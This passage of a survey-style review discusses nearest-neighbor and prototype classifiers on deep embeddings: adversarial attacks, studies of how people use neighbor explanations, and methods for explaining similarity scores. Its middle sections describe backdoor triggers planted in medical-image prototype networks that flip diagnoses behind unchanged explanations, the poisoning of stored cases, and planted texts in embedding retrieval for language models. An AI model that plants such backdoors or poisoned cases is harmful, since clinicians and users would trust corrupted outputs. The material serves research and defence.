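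Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, built both a stronger attack and a defense for color photographs. They started with a network already trained to resist altered images. Earlier attacks on a nearest-neighbor vote at one of its layers reduced accuracy to about 51%, and theirs reduced it to 36.7%. Training the network against their attack raised this to 43.6%. Across two image collections and several choices of layer, the defended networks were right 31% to 46% of the time. Before the attack, all 50 neighbors agreed for 87% of the photographs that resisted it and 23% of those that didn't. A unanimous list is some evidence that a small change won't flip the label.

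Without special training, newer embeddings are no safer. A place-recognition system locates a camera by finding the most similar photograph with a known location, which amounts to a vote with $k = 1$. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two such systems built on DINOv2, the network whose embeddings Geirhos and colleagues used for nearest-neighbor classification of ImageNet. They changed each color value by at most 1/255, too little to see. On four benchmarks, the most similar photograph then showed the right place for at most 0.2% of queries.

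They also retrained both systems to place an altered query where the original network had placed the unaltered one, and to rank a photograph of the right place first. On validation images, with slightly larger changes of 2/255 and 4/255, retraining raised the share of correct answers from zero to 47.3% for one system and 55.3% for the other, while the share on unaltered queries fell by no more than five points. On test photographs taken under very different conditions, that drop was as large as 24 points. Text queries have a similar weakness. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), changing one or two characters of a caption worsened CLIP's image retrieval.

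These attacks also undo agreement with human judgments. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used triplets in which people had chosen which of two images was more like a third. DINO's embeddings matched people's choices 90.2% of the time. After changes of up to 4/255 to the third image, they matched 1.1% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. High agreement with people on ordinary images therefore doesn't show that embeddings will resist attack.

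Nearly all of these experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and the stored cases, and an outsider would usually know less. The risk is greatest where someone has a motive to fool the classifier, as with filters that block unsafe images by comparing them with known examples. Croce and colleagues tested this use by changing unsafe images by up to 8/255 to make them pass as safe. Accuracy fell below 40% for the standard metrics and to 75% for a version of CLIP that they had trained to resist such changes.

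### Altering the stored cases

Adding two benign cases with the full tag changed the vote on the harmless-looking lesion to benign. Those cases were genuine and corrected an error, but the program would count two false ones in the same way. An adversary who can add cases to the collection could therefore change a vote without altering the query or the network.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that planted texts can reliably surface in embedding-similarity searches, across 11 datasets and 8 embedding models, some of them commercial. Those searches retrieve documents for language models and involve no vote, but a nearest-neighbor classifier on embeddings finds its neighbors the same way.

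A neighbor list can expose a planted case, because the case has to appear on the list to win votes. The reader can then ask where it came from and have it removed. The list doesn't reveal the opposite attack, which keeps a genuine case from ranking high. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) slightly altered images that CLIP was supposed to find from captions. For about 99% of the captions in two collections, the right image no longer ranked first. A retrieval classifier attacked this way would miss matches.

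### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the cases and left the query unchanged. In ProtoViT, a prototype network that classifies 200 bird species, they swapped each prototype for the part of a car photograph with the closest embedding, then readjusted the weights that turn similarity scores into a label. They did the same with photographs of 13 bird species outside the 200. The table gives the accuracy on bird photographs, in percent, for three versions of the network.

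| Version | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The smallest network lost almost 7 points of accuracy, but the best one lost only 1.5 and still recognized birds about 85% of the time. To explain why it classified a bird as a least auklet, the network matched the bird's eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. It also matched blue plumage to blue paintwork.

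The accuracy probably stayed high because the new embeddings were as close as possible to the old ones, so the similarity scores changed little, and the readjusted weights could make up for part of the difference. Prototypes work somewhat like landmarks, and 2,000 similarity scores can locate a bird in the embedding space whether the reference points come from birds or cars.

Replacing the prototype heads with headlights barely affected classification. It should have ruined classification if the network relied on what a sparrow's head looks like, as a reader who sees one beside a matching prototype naturally supposes. The pictures therefore constrain the network's reasoning much less than that reader thinks. The explanation was still faithful in the sense that it accurately recorded the network's comparison of birds with car parts.

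The cars also revealed the manipulation, since anyone would notice them. Most people would not notice the other bird species, which reduced the best network's accuracy about as little. A visitor to a bird reserve might accept a crane's wing as the reason for a label without knowing that the labeled species was not a crane.

Baniecki and Biecek tested only prototype networks. In a vote over whole stored cases, each neighbor's label counts directly, and there are no weights to readjust. But the program still votes using only embeddings and labels, so swapping the displayed photographs would not change any prediction.

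### A diagnosis that changes behind the same explanation

In their second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek tampered with the network itself. They put backdoors into PIP-Net, the prototype network with short explanations, for two tasks: telling malignant from benign skin lesions and abnormal from normal bone X-rays. A backdoor is a hidden rule, deliberately planted during training, that changes a model's answer whenever the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. Here the trigger was a small patch in a corner of the image.

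In one version of the attack, called disguising, the label changes but the explanation stays much the same. In the other, called the red herring, the network displays false evidence for the new label. Across the three networks trained for each task, which differed in design, the disguising trigger changed the label of 82% to 91% of lesion images and 75% to 84% of X-rays. The red herring trigger changed the label of 89% to 97% of lesion images and 78% to 96% of X-rays.

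Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by up to about 6 points, but one of the lesion networks lost only 0.1 points in the disguising attack and showed no measurable drop with red herrings. A hospital could not have detected the manipulation of this network by checking its accuracy on such images.

In the published examples, a doctor would see outlined regions on the lesion or the bone, but no outline around the patch that changed the answer. Looking through all of the network's prototypes would not help, because none of the images that illustrate them contains a trigger. Sometimes the disguise failed and the explanation highlighted the trigger. The attack also required control over training, which a company that supplies the network has but an ordinary user doesn't.

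Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. Such a model first estimates named features, such as wing color, and then computes the label from those estimates alone. An attacker could not replace its concepts with car parts, because people labeled the concepts in the training data. A backdoor should also be easier to find, since a reader can compare each named concept with the image. Baniecki and Biecek did not test this argument by attacking a concept bottleneck, and they say that nobody has yet published a backdoor attack on one.

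### The reply that all deep networks are fragile

An advocate of retrieval classifiers could answer that these weaknesses are not unique to them. Ordinary networks also fail on altered inputs, and the digit classifier in Papernot and McDaniel's tests did worse without the neighbors. Standard embeddings can degrade even without an adversary. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that widely used models have limited robustness to common image changes, which harms the applications built on them.

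This is a good reply to anyone who would choose an unexplained network because a vote can be fooled. But a retrieval classifier is also supposed to let its reader check the reasoning, and a disguised backdoor passes that check. In the car experiment, the labels stayed mostly right and only the explanation lost its meaning, so the problem wasn't fragility. An unexplained network can't mislead readers in this way because it shows them no cases. Baniecki and Biecek therefore warn of a "false sense of security" and see no stronger guarantee of correctness in prototype networks than in black boxes.

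Fragility also depends on how the model was trained. Croce and colleagues adjusted a plain gray image until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result looked like noise, so two images can be close neighbors and have nothing visible in common. With a version trained to resist altered images, the result was recognizable. Such training raised DINO's agreement with human similarity judgments from 1.1% to 72.2% under attack and from 90.2% to 90.9% on ordinary images. Resistance to attack and agreement with people can therefore improve together, at least for everyday images.

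### Defenses with guarantees

All the defenses so far rest on tests, and a stronger attack could still defeat them, as happened to deep k-nearest neighbors. A guarantee has to cover every possible small change. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, start from earlier proofs that a classifier based on the nearest prototype keeps its label within some distance $\varepsilon$ of an input. A deep embedding breaks this protection, because it can turn a tiny change in the image into a large move in the embedding space. They restore it by requiring that the network $f$ never stretch distances near $x$ by more than a factor $L$, the Lipschitz constant:

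$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the label is stable within $\varepsilon$ of the embedding $f(x)$, no change to the input smaller than $\varepsilon/L$ can alter it.

The theorem also applies to a neighbor vote. The (1, 3) scaling stretches distances at most threefold, so $L = 3$. The embedding of the harmless-looking query is about 1.38 from the nearest point at which its vote changes. Therefore, no change to its two features smaller than 1.38/3 = 0.46 can alter the verdict, while lowering the tag by 0.48 does. The guarantee is nearly exact, but the verdict, "malignant", is wrong. A bound on $L$ limits how fast distances change with a feature, but doesn't show whether the feature is relevant.

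$L$ is hard to establish for a deep network. Khalid and Paaßen add random noise to each training image and penalize the network if the embedding moves too far. This encourages the required property but doesn't prove it, because the penalty checks only random points and an adversary would look for the worst one. In tests with a simple one-step attack on three image collections, their network consistently resisted better than the same network without the penalty or without prototypes. On digits, it failed only when the images had changed so much that a person might not recognize them.

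On the two color-photo datasets, changes that people would ignore still flipped the label, and all the models were only about 70% accurate even without an attack. Khalid and Paaßen call this robustness "still not satisfactory for interpretability" and say that user studies should check how much interpretability remains with a deep embedding.

LipSim, a similarity metric that Croce and colleagues describe, has a proven bound because its network can't increase distances. They report that this constraint significantly reduces its agreement with human judgments on unaltered images, and they question whether it is practical for tasks such as filtering.

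## What readers conclude from the neighbors they are shown

Even if nobody has tampered with a classifier, its neighbors are useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from them. Researchers have shown neighbors or prototypes to hundreds of people, but they have used similar names for different measurements.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a person sees a model's label with an explanation, and accepts or rejects the label. Let $p$ be the share of labels that are right, $a_R$ the share of right labels the person accepts, and $a_W$ the share of wrong labels the person accepts. The accuracy of the person and the model as a team is

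$$T = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

The share of the model's errors that a person catches, $1 - a_W$, is a separate outcome. A person who accepts every label from a model that is right 90% of the time gets a team accuracy of 90% and catches no errors. A person who rejects every label catches all of them, so the difference $a_R - a_W$ is more informative than $1 - a_W$ alone. The difference is zero for anyone who accepts right and wrong labels equally often.

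None of these numbers measures whether the person is right about what the model uses. In the lesion example, a dermatologist might correctly reject "malignant" because the lesion looks harmless, without suspecting the hospital tag. The tag could still mislead her on a lesion that is harder to judge.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online to accept or reject a network's labels. About half judged ImageNet photographs, many of everyday objects, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence in its label. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training images whose embeddings were closest to the photograph's.

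The program took these neighbors only from the predicted class, so unlike the neighbors in a vote, they always agreed with the label. Participants could learn from them only by looking at the images. Before each question, every participant also read a definition of the label and saw three typical images of the class, so any benefit from the neighbors was in addition to what this material provided. The table covers 300 unaltered photographs from each collection, half of them misclassified.

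| Photographs | Shown with the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | Confidence and heatmap (GradCAM) | 89.1% | 40.6% | 48.5 |
| ImageNet | Confidence and three neighbors | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 |
| Dogs | Confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 |
| Dogs | Confidence and heatmap (GradCAM) | 77.8% | 60.5% | 17.3 |
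| Dogs | Confidence and three neighbors | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |

On ImageNet, the neighbors helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the three lorikeets shown as neighbors had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, the neighbors often came from a breed that a layperson can't tell from the right one, such as a mountain dog in place of a Gordon setter, and people accepted two thirds of the wrong labels. They caught 19% of the network's very confident errors with neighbors and 26% without.

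Yet when Nguyen and colleagues estimated team accuracy for the natural mix of dog photographs, the neighbors came out best, at 82.9%. The network alone, with a rule that rejected its less confident labels, reached 81.1%. Neighbors made people accept 4.4 points more of the right labels and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. By these averages, the team gains if

$$4.4\,p > 8.7\,(1-p)$$

which holds when the model is right more than about 66% of the time. This network was right on about 77% of the dogs. The gain was also largest on photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence, which made up 71% of the natural mix. People accepted 97.5% of these labels with neighbors and 86.7% without. A display can therefore raise team accuracy while making people worse at catching errors.

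The participants also judged photographs that the experimenters had altered slightly to fool the network. On the ImageNet photographs, they were most accurate when shown neighbors, judging 75.1% correctly. On the dog photographs, they were most accurate when shown only the network's confidence, and adding neighbors or a heatmap tended to make them agree with the wrong label. Readers may therefore be poor at catching errors on altered queries in fields they don't know well.

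In a smaller study, eleven machine-learning researchers judged ImageNet photographs. The six who saw neighbors were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw heatmaps. Lay participants who saw neighbors scored 76.1% on the same kind of mixture, so knowing how the program finds neighbors apparently made little difference, though six people are too few to be sure.

### Prototypes that people accepted

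*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. The researchers hid the names of the bird species so that people had to rely on the explanations. In the agreement task, each person saw ten photographs, five of them misclassified. Each photograph came with the explanation for one prediction, and the person rated how likely that prediction was to be right. The networks included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests for the presence of a prototype.

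| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) and three example images | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong. The evidence for this is mixed. Their study had no group without explanations, because the names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge by. The 53.6% for ProtoPNet is close to what guessing would give, but the figures for ProtoTree and the heatmaps are clearly above half. In the dog study, which did have a comparison group, people accepted wrong labels more often when they were shown neighbors.

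The last row comes from the supplementary material for *HIVE*. Adding three images of the predicted species to a heatmap helped people about as much as ProtoPNet's prototypes did, although the prediction did not use those images. People may have benefited simply from seeing the species.

In another task, people saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% by guessing. For these two networks, the task included only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the results don't show whether people can catch errors.

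The participants seem to have understood how the networks combined their scores, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly. But when they looked for the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's explanations, they judged only 52.8% of its predictions correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Their ratings suggest why. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of prototype networks, reproduces an example from HIVE in which ProtoTree scored its matches between 0.960 and 0.993 out of 1. On a scale from 1 ("not similar") to 4 ("similar"), people rated ProtoTree's matches 2.4 on average when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. The correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. A correlation is bound to be weak if nearly all the scores are close to 1, but that doesn't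 explain why people rated the matches so low.

In a test of ProtoPNet, people rated how closely prototypes resembled the image, averaging 2.9 for species they accepted and about 2.0 for species they rejected. They were deciding by resemblance, as the explanation leads people to do, but their ratings had no significant relationship to the network's scores.

Davoodi and colleagues object that the HIVE experimenters hid these scores and sorted the prototypes by species, which isn't how the network uses them. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether people can follow the calculation, and the workers in Davoodi's own study followed it very well. But to test whether people see the resemblance, the experimenters had to hide the scores, because participants could otherwise have copied them.

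Participants still valued explanations. They said they would prefer an unexplained model only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points more accurate for driving. Their rating of how well they understood the methods fell from 3.8 after the task to 3.5 after they learned how well they had done.

### Clinicians who see similar cases

Neighbors might help doctors more than laypeople, because doctors know more about their images than laypeople know about dogs. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) gave clinicians three forms of support from a neural network: a probability for each diagnosis, a simpler division of the diagnoses into two groups, and similar images retrieved from a collection. In their test with mobile devices, the probabilities worked better than the retrieved images. They also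 found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts, but this finding concerns AI support in general and doesn't show that retrieved images mislead people more than probabilities do.

Other studies give doctors the retrieved images together with their diagnoses. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, one expert and eight residents diagnosed 100 images of skin lesions. A day later they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180°, with the six closest images and their true diagnoses beside them. A reader could improve in such a study by copying the most common diagnosis without comparing any lesions, or by seeing each lesion a second time. As with a planted shortcut, adding a group that saw random images with the same diagnoses would show whether the similar images themselves help.

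*Engaging with AI* (2025) found a similar result in work that was not specific to neighbors. It compared how much people followed a model's right and wrong suggestions before and after the interface added some form of support. Neither visual nor textual explanations produced a significant improvement, and people still tended to over-rely on the model, following it when it was wrong.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models in place of human participants. In its reliance test, the language model sees a prediction about a person in census data, along with the two nearest training examples, their true labels, and the labels the classifier gave them. Showing both labels is useful for human readers too, because a classifier that mislabels the nearest known cases may well be wrong about the new one. But a language model is a poor substitute for people in a study of what people overlook,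 since it may overlook different things.

### Physicians who could edit the input

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians used an actual nearest-neighbor classifier. The program embedded a heartbeat from an electrocardiogram as 32 numbers, found its 50 nearest neighbors among 81,123 training beats, and chose whichever of four labels was most common among them. The screen showed how many neighbors had each label and overlaid the neighbors' curves.

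Eleven physicians and three medical students judged 12 beats with each of three displays. The baseline display showed an ordinary network's label and its probability, and highlighted parts of the curve. Four of the 12 predictions in each set were wrong.

| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted curve (baseline) | 64% | 73% | −9 |
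| Neighbors | 70% | 48% | 22 |
| Neighbors and editor | 67% | 50% | 17 |

This is the best result for neighbors so far. With the baseline, seven of the 14 participants talked themselves into a wrong prediction after leaning toward the right answer. With neighbors, participants often asked for more information before deciding, and all of them relied less on the prediction when the overlaid curves varied a lot. Some noticed beats that looked alike but had different labels, and asked how the annotators had labeled them. Unlike the model, the annotators had seen the beats before and after each one.

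The evidence is limited, since each figure for wrong predictions comes from only 56 judgments. The display also showed how the neighbors' labels were split. A split of 30 to 20 is itself a reason to doubt the prediction, and participants in the dog study got no such warning.

Suresh and colleagues considered spacing the neighbors on the screen by their distance from the query, but decided to show only their order because distance in the embedding space "is not a value that is meaningful or familiar to the user." A reader who sees only the order can't tell when one neighbor is much less similar to the query than the one before it. In the lesion example under the (1, 3) scaling, the three nearest cases are between 0.67 and 0.80 from the query, and the fourth is 2.70 away.

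With the editor, participants could amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of the heartbeat and see how the neighbors changed. Editing an input can test a hypothesis about the metric when looking at the neighbors can't, which is often the case. For example, the lesion with a score of 0.9 and the full tag has the same three neighbors under both scalings, so a dermatologist can't tell from the list which feature the metric stretches. Erasing the tag shows which one it is, because the neighbors change only if the metric stretches the tag.

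People can test only the changes the editor allows. The four heartbeat edits, for example, could not show whether the metric matched beats by recording device. A predicted change can also happen for a different reason than the person expects. Normal beats made up 89.3% of the training data, and edits that participants expected to produce an abnormal label sometimes brought up more normal neighbors instead. Someone who predicts that stretching a beat will make it "normal" may therefore be right even if width has no special importance in the metric. An equally large edit of another kind would be a useful control.

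One physician thought that the classifier had labeled a beat "ventricular ectopic" (an irregular beat that starts in the lower chambers) because it was narrow. The physician predicted that stretching the beat would change the label to "normal", saw this happen, and became more confident in the original label. But stretching the beat tested what the classifier responds to, not whether the label was right. Another participant said that the main spike of a ventricular ectopic beat should be broad, so if the first physician was right about the classifier, the result was arguably a reason to doubt the label. Such reasoning may be part of why the editor did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions.

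Ten of the 14 participants explained predictions by clinical features they saw in the neighbors. One said, "It's this elevation and this space that's making it think ventricular." Such remarks were counted in favor of neighbors, but nobody checked whether the model used those features. The other studies didn't check this either, and instead measured team accuracy and error detection or asked people to rate similarity, as the students did for ProtoSSL. Even Adebayo and colleagues, who planted a shortcut and so knew what the model relied on, asked participants only whether they would recommend the model.

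Experimenters could use the editor to get the missing measurement by running the harder version of the forward simulation test, in which people predict the neighbors instead of the label. Before making each edit, participants could write down how they expect it to change the list of neighbors, and the experimenters could score their predictions.

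## Can the similarity score itself be explained?

To predict how an edit will change the neighbors, a reader needs some idea of what the similarity score depends on. Some researchers want to provide this through metric-level explanations, which explain why the model scored two particular inputs as similar. If a program could divide each score among features of the query and the stored case, readers would learn how the case voted and also why it ranked high, which is the step critics find missing.

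In the lesion example, the account is easy to write. Under the (1, 3) scaling, the query's embedding is (0.1, 3.0) and case A's is (0.9, 3.0). Their dot product is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 3.0 \times 3.0 = 0.09 + 9 = 9.09$$

The lesion contributes 0.09 to the score and the hospital tag contributes 9, or 99% of the total. A dermatologist who saw these numbers beside A's photograph would know that the program had mainly compared equipment marks. Cosine similarity divides both contributions by the same vector lengths, so their shares of the score stay the same.

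Nobody can read off the shares like this in a real network, where the features are pixels or words, but researchers have proposed several ways to calculate them.

### What a single heatmap leaves out

An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of a single input matter, but a similarity score depends on two inputs, and what matters in one depends on the other. For example, the query's tag contributes 9 to its score with case A but nothing to its score with case D, which has no tag.

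Two heatmaps, one for each image, still don't show which parts of the images were matched with each other. Suppose two photographs each contain a lesion and a ruler, and their similarity score is 10. If the network matches lesion with lesion and ruler with ruler, and each match adds 5 to the score, both heatmaps give 5 to the lesion and 5 to the ruler. If it instead matches each lesion with the other photograph's ruler, perhaps because both have a dark edge, and each match again adds 5, the heatmaps are the same. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs a table of how much each pair of parts adds to the score, with a row for each part of one image and a column for each part of the other.

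*Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a related failure. Methods such as LIME make many small changes to an input and fit a linear formula to the results. If the input is two examples joined together, the formula gives each feature a fixed effect, so it can't express whether the two examples differ. Suppose a metric scores two photographs 1 if both or neither have a tag, and 0 if only one does. Adding the tag to the first photograph raises the score in half the cases, when the second has it, and lowers it in the other half. The best linear formula therefore gives the tag no weight, although the tag alone determines the score.

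Ramamurthy and colleagues instead fit a distance formula near the pair they want to explain:

$$\delta(x, y) \approx (x - y)^{\top} A \, (x - y)$$

The matrix $A$ has an entry for every pair of features. For "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard", the language model's distance was 0.38. Each instrument added to the distance, but the entry for the pair "harp" and "keyboard" was negative and canceled part of it, presumably because both are instruments. The researchers also tested how well the formula for one pair of sentences predicted the model's distance for a similar pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.245 with the full matrix and 0.462 with LIME. The full matrix did much better, but its error is still large.

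### Tracing the score back through the layers

BiLRP, the method Kauffmann and colleagues used to trace similarity scores to X-ray annotations and logos, comes from Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. They start with a network that only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Its dot product splits exactly into pairs of features:

$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle \, x_i \, x'_{i'}$$

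Here $x_i$ is a feature of one input, $x'_{i'}$ is a feature of the other, and $W_{:,i}$ is the column of $W$ that multiplies feature $i$. The (1, 3) scaling keeps the two features separate, so only matching features contribute. If the network instead combines them into a single number, the lesion score plus three times the tag, the query becomes 3.1, case A becomes 3.9, and their product is 12.09. The two lesions contribute 0.09 and the two tags 9. The query's lesion and A's tag contribute 0.3, and the query's tag and A's lesion contribute 2.7. These last two terms, which match a tag with a lesion, make up about a quarter of the score.

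For a deep network, BiLRP relies on an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes one output number and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for each of the $h$ numbers in the embedding, separately for the two images, and combines the results:

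$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im} \, R'_{i'm}$$

$R_{im}$ is the share of the $m$-th number that LRP assigns to pixel $i$ of the first image, and $R'_{i'm}$ is the corresponding share for pixel $i'$ of the second image. The setting $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Eberle and colleagues prove that the pair scores add up to the dot product for a common type of network if its layers add no constants.

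One test of BiLRP used a task with a known answer. A small network was trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, which it did almost perfectly, so a correct explanation should link only the matching digits. The simplest baseline didn't distinguish matching from non-matching digits. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$ came closer to the right answer but added some spurious negative contributions, and setting $\gamma$ to 0.09 removed most of these.

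This is good evidence that BiLRP can recover known matches, but the researchers could use those matches to see which value of $\gamma$ worked best. They had no known matches to check against for VGG-16, a much larger image network, where they set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in early layers and reduced it to 0 in late ones. The network was also so large that they first randomly compressed its output to 100 numbers, so the resulting explanations are of an approximate similarity score.

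Some of the matches in photographs were sensible, such as the eyes of two birds, but BiLRP also matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. It traced the similarity of two pictures of large animals to a small white calf at the side of one. Eberle and colleagues call the calf the true reason for the score. Painting over it and recomputing the score would test that directly.

In another experiment, BiLRP highlighted little more than the eyes or nose when VGG-16 compared faces using its last layer before the classifier. It highlighted more of the face when VGG-16 used an earlier layer. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart, so they trained a simple classifier on each layer. On a collection of 605 people, accuracy was 62% with the earlier layer and 19% with the last one.

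They also used BiLRP on numerical tables in astronomy books from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century. With one pair of tables, they could see that VGG-16 was matching table borders, while a network they had designed for the task matched the digits. A single pair can reveal a fault like this, but it can't show that a metric is free of faults on other pairs.

### Measuring from a reference input

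Integrated Jacobians, which Lucas Möller and colleagues developed for text, starts from a reference input that is supposed to contain no information, such as a blank image. It follows the embedding as the input changes gradually from the reference into the real one. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, give the formula for the similarity $f$ of inputs $s$ and $t$ as

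$$f(s, t) \approx \sum_{i,j} \sum_k (s - r_s)_i \, J^s_{ik} \, J^t_{kj} \, (t - r_t)_j$$

where $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the references. $J^s_{ik}$ measures how strongly the $k$-th number of the embedding responds to feature $i$, averaged over the steps between the reference and the real input. Each term of the outer sum is the contribution of one pair of features. In an example in Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey of such methods, two sentences had a similarity of 0.618, and with 50 steps the contributions were off by only 0.001.

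For the lesion query and case A, a blank reference of (0, 0) gives 0.09 for the lesion and 9 for the tag, as before. Now suppose that a dermatologist uses as the reference a typical harmless image from the same hospital, with features (0, 1.0), because it seems uninformative. The query and A both have the same tag as this reference, so the tag's contribution falls from 9 to 0, while the lesion still contributes 0.09. The choice of reference therefore determines which features can appear in the explanation.

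The method has an exact and an approximate version. In the exact version, the contributions always add up to the score, but the model needs further training first, so the contributions explain a slightly different model. The approximate version works on any model of this kind. According to Opitz and colleagues, both Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP need a backward pass through the network for every number in each embedding. For 20 neighbors and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, that is 21,000 passes, even if the program reuses the query's results.

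Shankar and colleagues used the approximate version to compare CLIP with human eye movements. In a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake in the picture before anyone mentioned it, while people who heard "the boy will move" looked at several movable objects. CLIP's attributions shifted in a similar way across the 18 pictures from that experiment. In all four versions of CLIP, a verb like "eat" concentrated the attributions on the object the sentence was about to name more than a verb like "move" did.

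Resembling human gaze makes the explanations plausible, but it is not evidence that they are faithful. The network may not match words with images as people do, so a faithful explanation could look nothing like human gaze. The researchers also set all negative contributions to zero, because others consider them unreliable, and rescaled the rest. As a result, the contributions no longer add up to the similarity score. They tried other treatments and kept this one because it worked best.

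### Hiding parts of the inputs

A third approach needs only the model's scores. The program hides random parts of an image and its caption, records the similarity each time, and works out how much each part and each pair of parts adds. Baniecki, Muschalik and Fumagalli (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, call their version FIxLIP. It borrows from game theory by treating the parts as players in a team whose payoff is the similarity score. If $M$ is the set of visible parts, FIxLIP approximates the score as

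$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

Here $e_i$ is the effect of part $i$ alone, and $e_{ij}$ is the additional effect when both $i$ and $j$ are visible. For the metric that gives 1 when both photographs have a tag or neither does, the solution is $e_0 = 1$, an effect of −1 for each tag, and a pair effect of 2, which the linear formula leaves out. Baniecki and colleagues report that methods with pair effects outperformed methods without them on two large image collections, MS COCO and ImageNet.

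*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) applies FIxLIP to a version of CLIP for medical images and reports that the output is hard to read. The model splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", and FIxLIP gives each fragment its own effects. Some of the partly hidden captions also contain "sad" without "dle", which no real caption would. The paper uses a grammar program to group the fragments into phrases, so that FIxLIP shows or hides a whole phrase at a time.

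On 128 short captions, the fitted formula with phrases reproduced the model's scores with a median adjusted $R^2$ above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit and the adjustment penalizes formulas with many terms. On captions of more than 30 words, the original version had over 70 parts, which can form more than 2,400 pairs. Even with 50,000 random hidings, its adjusted $R^2$ was negative for two captions, so the explanation was no better than always giving the average score. The version with phrases did much better.

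Another test adds or removes the parts in order of their supposed importance and checks how quickly the score changes. On short captions, phrases scored 0.79 and fragments 0.73, a small gap given how much the results varied between captions. On long captions, fragments did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the fragments captured the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs, which the phrases deliberately leave out. If so, the model does respond to them, and the phrase-based explanation is more plausible but less faithful.

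### Matching patches before the network averages them

Many image networks produce an embedding for each cell of a grid laid over the image and then average the cells into one embedding. For these networks, a dot product splits without any backward passes. If $h_i$ and $h'_j$ are the cell embeddings of two images with $N$ cells each, then

$$z \cdot z' = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} h_i \cdot h'_j$$

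The score is the exact sum of the similarities between each cell in the first image and each cell in the second. With a 7 × 7 grid, the sum has 2,401 terms. The method doesn't apply to networks that combine the cells in some other way.

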